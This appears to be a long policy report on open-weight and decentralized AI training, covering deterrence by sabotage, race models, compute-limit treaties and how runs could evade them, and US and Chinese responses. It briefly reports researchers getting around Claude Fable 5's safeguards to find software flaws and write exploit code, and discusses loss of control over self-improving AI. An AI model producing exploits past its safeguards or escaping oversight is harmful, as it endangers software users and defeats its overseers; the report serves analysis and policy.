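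The paper presents publishing model weights as more worrying than theft by a rival superpower, because a government that steals a model has reasons to keep it from terrorists, whereas published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". It therefore proposes an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. For less capable models, it supports weighing the costs and benefits of each release.

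Open releases limit how long secrecy can keep an ability scarce. About five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete working attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could too. Even perfect security at Anthropic would not have extended that period. Five months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, and Hendrycks and colleagues defend nonproliferation as a way to gain time for more durable protection.

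Decentralized runs make conventional security almost impossible. Nobody vetted the participants in Covenant-72B, and each of them held a full copy of the model. Pluralis's scheme for unextractable models would be more secure, but only if no attacker controlled too many machines. Under a formula from Long and colleagues, with 20 stages, five copies and 100,000 time steps, an attack would be likely to succeed once the attacker controlled about 4% of the network. An intelligence agency could afford that share of any network built so far.

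Most collectives intend to publish their weights, so theft is not a concern for them. They can still weaken other developers' secrecy by publishing their methods. Marin's record of design decisions and failed experiments would help a foreign developer about as much as an American one, though it contains none of the leading companies' unpublished techniques.

### How much a lead is worth

Suppose a country is twelve months ahead of its rival, and open models trail its best models by four months. The rival can download the best open model, so it is effectively four months behind. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, the gap shrinks from 14 points to under 5.

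The same delay covers a larger gap if the leader's progress speeds up. For a lag of m months, and a leader that improves a times as fast as today:

gap = 14 × a × m ÷ 12

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, in which AI systems take over AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year.

| Lag in months | Leader's speed compared with today | Gap in index points | Months of progress at today's pace |
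|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 9.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 47 | 40 |

With a speed-up of more than threefold, a four-month lead would be worth more than a twelve-month lead is today. With a tenfold speed-up, the same lead would equal more than three years at today's pace. The index has never measured a gap that large between the best open and closed models, so the 47-point figure is only a rough sign that the leader would be far ahead.

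The formula also assumes that open developers stay the same number of months behind. If only the leader had AI systems that could speed up research, open developers would fall further behind with each new level. If those systems were available for download, anyone with enough chips could speed up too.

The four-month lag starts at a closed model's release, so it understates the gap when the leader keeps a finished model secret. If the leader held a model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, open models that arrived four months after its release would be eleven months behind the leader's internal work. A rival that was twelve months behind would gain only one month by downloading them. Open models erode a lead in released products much more than a lead in unreleased ones, unless open developers can make the same discoveries independently.

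### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and expect these threats to prevent any state from gaining one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried government might begin with espionage, then secretly degrade a rival's training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the datacenter's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the datacenter. The paper presents this as a description of incentives states already have, and does not recommend attacking anyone.

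This kind of deterrence works only if outsiders can find and damage the project. Large datacenters are vulnerable because satellites can see them and no current defence protects them from hypersonic missiles. The paper estimates that building one underground could take three to five times as long. Deterrence also requires an identifiable government whose decision-makers respond rationally to threats. The paper therefore recommends keeping large numbers of chips away from extremists and rogue states.

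A model meant for open release can still be sabotaged during training, since companies like Moonshot and Meta train their models in known datacenters. Once the weights are public, sabotage achieves nothing. Publication may also remove some of the motive for sabotage, because a country that gives its best model away cannot monopolise it. But MAIM also addresses the danger that someone loses control of an AI that is improving itself, and that danger grows with the number of people who can start the process.

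The more hardware that process needs, the easier it would be to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the process by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at about 100 times human speed. If each copy needed its own 24 H100s, as a copy of Kimi K3 does, the project would take up 240,000 chips, most of a datacenter like Colossus 1. If each set of 24 could serve a hundred copies, 2,400 chips would be enough, and a rival would have trouble distinguishing that cluster from thousands of ordinary ones.

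A decentralized run has no single building to attack. Its machines might be in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own, and there may be no government behind it to threaten. But some forms of sabotage would be easier. The paper's list includes poisoning data and corrupting gradients, and in a permissionless run a foreign agency could join and submit harmful updates. Gauntlet, the screening system for Covenant-72B, would reject crude ones but might miss subtle ones. An agency could also attack the coordinating machines that a network like Pluralis-8B depends on.

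States could also use decentralized training to protect their own projects. A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites, like the one Epoch AI described, would give an attacker 23 datacenters to disable instead of one. Such a run would still be easy to find, and the fibre between the sites would be another target.

Collectives pose the least difficulty for MAIM. Under the paper's proposal, rivals would show each other enough of their work to prove that it is harmless, and Marin published its design, forecasts and training loss during the run.

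Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that AI development may one day need less centralization and compute, and suggest that AI systems could then help inspect projects without revealing their secrets. Inspectors would still need to know where the projects were.

### Promoting national models abroad

A government that promotes its country's models abroad wants to gain something from their adoption, such as revenue, technical standards or political influence. The AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values". Its strategic reason was that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research (quoted in FedScoop, 2025). The plan's support for open models surprised some observers. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) notes that some officials worried China was already benefiting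 from knowledge that Americans shared.

Open releases can therefore be a tool of national competition. They are easy to adopt, since anyone can use the model without an account or contract. Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which closely fits the Plan's reasoning.

Open-weight models give a government less power over the people who adopt them. Washington could order an American company to stop serving a foreign customer, but it cannot disable weights that the customer has downloaded. Users can also fine-tune away whatever values the developer trained in. The remaining influence comes mostly from users who have built products around one family of models and will want its next version.

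China has so far gained more from this instrument than the United States has. Most of the popular open models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that American companies increasingly choose them because they are cheaper. American officials disagreed over whether to restrict these models or help American developers compete with them. The White House's August 2026 framework for testing new models does not cover open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition.

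Decentralized projects tend to spread whichever open models are best, regardless of origin. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, for example, are American companies, but both have built on Chinese models. Public projects such as Apertus and EUROPA can reduce dependence on foreign models by giving countries adequate models of their own, though Apertus is still too weak to replace the leading models for most purposes.

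### A model of the race

Plans to stay ahead can also affect how carefully people build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a simple mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

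A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth e × s, so the gain is ε × e × s/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

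s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If each team knows only its own capability, x, weaker teams take more risks:

s = x ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1)

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, the difference between their capabilities. The safer the leader is, the more tempting this becomes, because the runner-up could win without taking such large risks. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it:

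s = Δ ÷ e

In all three cases, s cannot go above 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. These are the results for μ = 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

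More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in every row. The risk here also rises when teams know more, although at low μ and low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

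Open releases seem to move the real race towards the dangerous cases in the table. They bring more developers close to the frontier, and anyone can test a published model to see how capable its developer is. They also reduce the leader's advantage, Δ. When all capabilities are known, halving Δ halves the leader's safety, which supports the idea that a lead can allow the leader to be cautious.

The model fits less well in other respects. It draws each team's capability independently, whereas open developers get some of theirs by copying the leader, and those who only copy cannot win. Projects like Marin and Covenant-72B barely count as contestants because they have a small fraction of the frontier's compute. The model also ends when the first AI appears and considers only the winner's precautions, so it omits the risk that, with open weights, hundreds of careless users might follow a careful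 winner within months.

Openness could also reduce enmity, if developers expected to share in a rival's success. In the bottom row of the table, going from two teams to five while halving enmity raises the risk only from 42% to 45%. Whether openness makes the race more dangerous therefore depends on how much it reduces enmity, which is an input to the model.

### Bostrom on openness

Four years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* applied similar reasoning to developers who publish their work. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader when superintelligence becomes possible.

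A close race would make it hard for the leader to pause. In Bostrom's example, making a finished system safe takes another six months. If rivals are four months behind and keep working, a leader who pauses to do this ends up two months behind them. With an eight-month lead, the leader would finish the safety work with two months to spare. A developer also needs a large enough lead to adopt safety measures that make its system slower. This is a serious argument against open releases near the frontier, but rivals who mostly copy the leader would also slow down during a pause.

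Bostrom also sees advantages in openness. Outside researchers can examine the systems, and they may be less prone than the developers to wishful thinking about safety. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself. A firm commitment to share could make developers less desperate to win, but a company that can stop publishing at any time has not made one. Meta, for example, published Muse Spark Open while keeping its newest models closed.

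Bostrom mainly discusses openness as the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Marin does this, but the leading open-weight companies publish much less, so rivals must still work out for themselves how to make better models. Open weights should therefore narrow the gap between competitors less than full openness would.

Who benefits from openness depends on what is scarce. If the last step to superintelligence is a clever idea, openness helps small groups, since any of them might add that idea to what everyone already knows. If computing power is scarce, influence goes to those who can afford chips. Bostrom thought one company or small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. No single company owns most AI chips today, but five American companies together do, so openness about methods would probably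 leave those companies in a strong position.

Bostrom expects that publishing code and scientific results would make nationalisation less likely, because work spread over many countries is harder for one government to take over. Publishing information about capabilities could have the opposite effect, because a government could use it to decide when and where to intervene. As long as frontier training needs hundreds of thousands of chips, a government could start taking control by seizing the datacenters on its own territory, even if every algorithm they used were public.

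## Agreements that limit training by counting compute

Governments that fear the outcome of an AI race can agree to limit it instead of trying to win. Ideally they would limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Most proposals therefore limit training compute, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide. This approach works best when frontier training happens in a few conspicuous places, so decentralized training directly challenges it.

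### How a compute limit would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, give the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

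Countries that joined would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into larger, monitored datacenters and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

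The limit of 16 comes from how long a small cluster would take to do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 50% utilisation:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At this speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. The treaty would not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP and would ban those above 10²⁴. For runs in between, developers would submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would each have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list.

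Large datacenters are easy to find because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence agencies could probably track those of about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be very hard to find. For those smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with people who build datacenters.

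Inspectors could install cameras in a registered datacenter, measure its power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to monitor nuclear facilities. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips, since training has usually needed much faster links than running a finished model. Methods like SparseLoCo reduce that difference, however.

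### The thresholds and the runs so far

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but they trigger duties rather than bans. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

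| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10²² | Developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run | 0.02 |
| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | The treaty bans the run | 2 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers must carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing | 21 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish safety information and report incidents | 210 |

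None of the decentralized runs described earlier reached 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used the most compute, about half that amount. Covenant-72B, Consilience and Pluralis-8B would have needed approval under the draft treaty, while Orion-100B fell below even the lower threshold.

Getting approval for Covenant-72B would have been nearly impossible, because the draft treaty requires inspectors at "the training facility" and the run had at least 70 participants in different places. Unless the treaty's technical body changed the procedure, the lower threshold would in practice ban decentralized runs.

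The registration rule would also have covered Covenant-72B. Each participant's server had eight B200 chips, which are about as fast as 18 H100s, so every server would have exceeded the limit on its own. A typical machine in Pluralis-8B was far below the limit. But the draft also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to work together. A large enough network of home computers would therefore break the rules, though its members would be difficult to find.

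Current laws also miss strong models that companies train in datacenters. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated training compute of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The draft treaty would have banned Kimi K2.5, along with K2-Horizon, Apertus and Marin's largest model. The treaty's upper threshold would affect collectives with access to a supercomputer well before it affected any network of volunteers.

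Decentralized runs could pass the legal thresholds within a few years. If they kept growing fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's size in March 2026, the time to reach a threshold T would be:

t = ln(T ÷ (4.8 × 10²³)) ÷ ln(5)

At this rate, decentralized training would take 1.9 years to reach the EU threshold (early 2028) and 3.3 years to reach California's (mid-2029). Both dates may be too early, since Pluralis-8B, the one large run completed after Covenant-72B, was much smaller.

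### Company training and community training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy debates often treat as the same problem. "Distributed" training runs across several datacenters under a central coordinator, while "decentralised" training relies on volunteers contributing over the internet without one. Both use the same technical methods, but their consequences for governments are very different.

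Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to reinforce the dominance of large companies, because it mainly helps them get around shortages of electricity. It also makes training harder to detect, because several medium-sized sites attract less attention than one enormous one. Among forms of deliberate evasion, the researchers worry most about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees its full size. Low-communication methods make this more feasible, though the researchers are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

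Decentralised training could spread advanced capabilities to more people, especially if the companies that now publish weights stop doing so. It could also make models harder to shut down. Kryś and colleagues accept that open weights already do this, but running a large model for many users still takes expensive clusters, whose owners a government can regulate. If contributors' machines coordinated directly with one another, the network might both train and run a model with nobody to hold accountable.

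No network had reached that stage when the paper came out, and the later runs didn't either, since Pluralis-8B needed Pluralis's own machines and a company was in charge of Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the field's most prominent startups had raised only about $145 million in total, less than Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The startups said they aimed to match o3, a leading OpenAI model, by the end of 2025, but even Covenant-72B fell far short of it.

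The paper does not conclude that governments should suppress decentralised training. Decentralised training could give people an alternative to a few powerful companies and let hospitals or carmakers contribute to a model without handing over private data. If models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and defences improve, intervention may be unnecessary. Export controls remain useful because low-communication training changes how developers connect chips but does not reduce how many they need.

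Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the danger to regulation is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity to train a frontier model, even when each company's sites are counted together. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. If providers shared this information, they could also notice a customer who split a training run between them. This argument is convincing for distributed training at the frontier, but it applies less to volunteers who train smaller models on their own machines.

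### Which models the rules can reach

Epoch AI takes a middle position, concluding that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect if enforcement depends on training taking place in large datacenters. Rules could still reach frontier models, which no internet project can match, but they would have little effect on models small enough for a network to train. Judging by Covenant-72B, that currently means models trained with up to around 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

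Models of a given size also keep getting better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep banning the same capabilities, the treaty would have to lower its upper threshold at the same rate:

threshold after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, close to what contributors with consumer graphics cards used to train Pluralis-8B. The registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one. Governments would then need to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Decentralized projects have so far achieved only part of these efficiency gains, so they might take longer to become dangerous in this way.

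The treaty restricts research as well as training because better methods can arrive suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make such advances, so governments could check on them through interviews and intelligence work.

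The treaty's restrictions on research could burden research collectives more than its compute limits do. Marin publishes its designs, experiments and failures so that others can build better models, and much of that work would probably count as restricted research. A collective could stay under every compute threshold and still break the treaty by publishing a more efficient training method.

### Proposed repairs

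Rahman concludes that distributed training weakens compute thresholds unless governments tighten the rules for registering hardware. One way to tighten them is to count memory as well as speed, because a machine's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

A memory limit would also affect people who only want to run a model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so loading the whole model into AI chips' memory would require a registered cluster. GLM-5.3, at 377 gigabytes, would be well under the limit.

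Governments could also track chips from the factory onwards. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. Inspectors could therefore record almost every new chip at a few sites and follow it to a registered datacenter.

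Chips already in use are harder to account for. If governments located 99% of those sold by the end of 2025, the missing 1% would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than three times that 1%. Under the treaty, governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to notice when people combine chips into larger clusters, and would not try to register every graphics card.

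The draft includes protected channels for reporting violations, and rewards for using them. This whistleblower protection would help most with secret projects that need many employees. Permissionless runs recruit in public, so a regulator could have learned about Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B from the organisers' announcements, but would have needed other sources to identify every contributor.

Duties on the companies that host models or rent out chips could close some of the remaining gaps. Kryś and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, as banks do, and monitoring the kind of work customers run, but warn that progress on both is too slow. These duties would cover contributors who rent servers, as most of Covenant-72B's probably did, and companies that later sell access to the model, but not someone with a suitable graphics card at home.

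Reinforcement learning may make these agreements harder to verify. Transformer notes that as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, companies might depend less on the large sites and fibre links that make their work easy to observe.

### Who would sign

The United States and China would run Scher and colleagues' treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

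An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers of open models. American and Chinese companies made six of the seven leading open models released between July and December 2026, and the French company Mistral made the other. But because governments, not companies, would sign the agreement, each government would then have to pass laws that applied to everyone under its authority.

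The United States has changed its domestic law before to implement international agreements. In 1998, after joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons, it passed a law to make its companies comply. It also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US Constitution might require the government to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

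Those laws applied mainly to companies with factories and products. AI developers are more varied.

| Developer | Example | Where a government could enforce the treaty | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta, Moonshot | The company, its executives and its datacenters | Work it moves to a country outside the treaty |
| Collective with paid staff | Marin | Open Athena and CoreWeave | Methods it has already published |
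| Public project | Apertus | The state's own supercomputer | The government would be stopping its own project |
| Network with an organiser | Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B | The organiser and companies that rent out servers | Contributors in other countries, some with a full copy of the model |
| Network without an organiser | None yet | Individual contributors | Finding them all, and persuading every country involved to act |

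Moonshot and Meta are probably the easiest to control, since they have more to lose than an anonymous contributor and cannot easily hide. Marin would be nearly as easy, because it already publishes its code and most of what an inspector would want to see. However, its largest run used 2.5 times the compute the treaty would allow.

Apertus, a public Swiss model, used about six times as much training compute as the treaty's upper threshold, so Switzerland could not have trained it as a member without an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for activities that its technical body considers safe, but the United States or China could veto them. European governments that fund models to depend less on those two countries would need both countries' consent to exceed the threshold.

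Volunteers would be the hardest group to control. A government could make it a crime to contribute to an unapproved run and might prosecute a few people with large servers, but prosecuting thousands for lending a graphics card would be expensive and unpopular. Each government would also need the others to enforce the rules. If American authorities stopped every contributor in the United States, a permissionless network could continue on machines in countries that had not signed the agreement or did not enforce it.

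The treaty would pressure such countries by denying them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could escalate to sanctions and eventually sabotage. These measures target whole countries, so they would be poorly suited to a small network with a few thousand graphics cards.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the title is that all the laboratories would be better off slowing down together, but each gains by continuing if the others stop. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

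On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while development continues. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

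OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of T tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_T)]

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two would lower its perplexity to 2. Perplexity avoids a weakness of compute thresholds, because a model that predicts text equally well with less training gets the same score. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason, but is unsure whether it is exactly the right metric.

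Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures but identified three drawbacks of using pre-training loss as a measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it easily, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not measure. The last drawback matters for decentralized projects too, since reinforcement learning is the easiest part of training to distribute over the internet.

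A collective could easily follow a perplexity limit. Marin shows its training loss live, and Covenant-72B's validator measured loss throughout the run. But inspectors can't measure a run's loss until training has begun, though they can estimate its compute beforehand. Even if the organisers of a run like Covenant-72B stopped at the limit, any participant with a full copy of the model could continue training it.

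Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal also sets no initial limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no penalty. OpenAI argues that careful laboratories need shared rules so they do not fall behind, and says its pause in September did real harm to its competitive position.

Shared rules protect a careful laboratory only from competitors that accept them. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to ten months in 2026, so a developer outside the agreement might reach a limit within a year after the signatories stopped there, though it might take longer if it had relied on copying their models. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. The limits would last only if Moonshot, Z.ai and their successors also signed, or if their governments made them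 comply.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement between governments that has broader aims and no compute threshold. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

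Open developers could meet some of these conditions more easily than closed developers could. Outside experts can test open weights without asking permission, and they can also examine how Marin and K2-Horizon were trained. Reporting incidents is harder, because a developer cannot see what people do with copies of its model. Intervening after release and keeping the model from bad actors are harder still. If governments interpreted these last two conditions strictly, developers could not publish the weights of any model those governments considered dangerous.

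The Compact would also leave out Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, where public institutions trained Apertus and K2-Horizon, because neither country is a member of the G20. Each member government would have to decide how to turn the guardrails into duties for its own developers.

Britain has no dedicated AI law yet. It intends to seek international agreement before introducing one, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the AI Security Institute. He questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind directly, but a network without an organiser would have no leader to question.

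## What governments can do once weights are public

Governments cannot disable a model that people have already downloaded, though they can shut down a closed model within hours. In June 2026, for example, a US order led Anthropic to disable two closed models for every user. Once weights are public, governments can still pressure the companies that develop, host or buy open models, choose which models their own agencies use, and help likely victims of misuse protect themselves. In the second half of 2026, the US government considered most of these measures and the Chinese government drafted its own controls.

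### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including those it employed.

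Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and public access returned the next day.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but if it was right, the order only denied foreign attackers what they could get elsewhere.

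Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic could apply the filter to all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Five Democratic senators argued in August that such unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said in an interview that low prices and the freedom to fine-tune matter more, though he agreed that unpredictability makes the problem worse (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). The delivery company DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most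 sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open models.

### Washington's debate over Chinese open models

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. In 2025, according to Axios, they discussed a trade blacklist, an official warning to businesses, supply-chain rules and an order making hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all four. An interagency committee did approve adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the blacklist, but the administration held off on listing them, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

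Within a week of Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that both officials distinguished covert, large-scale distillation from ordinary distillation and continued to support open models in general.

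The accusation of theft gave the administration a way to act against particular Chinese companies without restricting American open models. The accusation was also open to dispute. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation of the White House debate over restricting Chinese AI developers. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist, a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, and limits on which models federal agencies could use. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives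 at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would use the issue to secure their market position.

The two companies' public positions were milder than this suggests. OpenAI said both open and closed models have a role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's capabilities and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

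Smaller companies also objected to a ban. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. The signatories argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs while foreign competitors kept using the same models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of asking the government to eliminate their competition.

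Most of the companies involved stood to gain or lose money. Restrictions would have removed cheap competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, while open models create demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's servers. These interests are a reason to rely more on tests of the models than on what companies say about them, though they do not make either side's argument wrong.

By August, the administration had backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Its new voluntary framework lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The White House has not published the text, but Axios reports that it explicitly rules out restricting open models after release. The framework left unresolved how to treat Chinese open models.

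Since then, the government's known measures have focused on what developers need rather than on finished models. In November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad and removed model weights from its list of controlled items. The U.S. and Chinese governments also agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping visited the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

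### Whom each measure would reach

The proposals differ mainly in which companies would have to obey them. For example, a hosting ban would immediately affect American cloud providers, while blacklisting a developer would mostly affect its next model.

| Measure | Effect on the developer | Effect on hosts | Effect on business users | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
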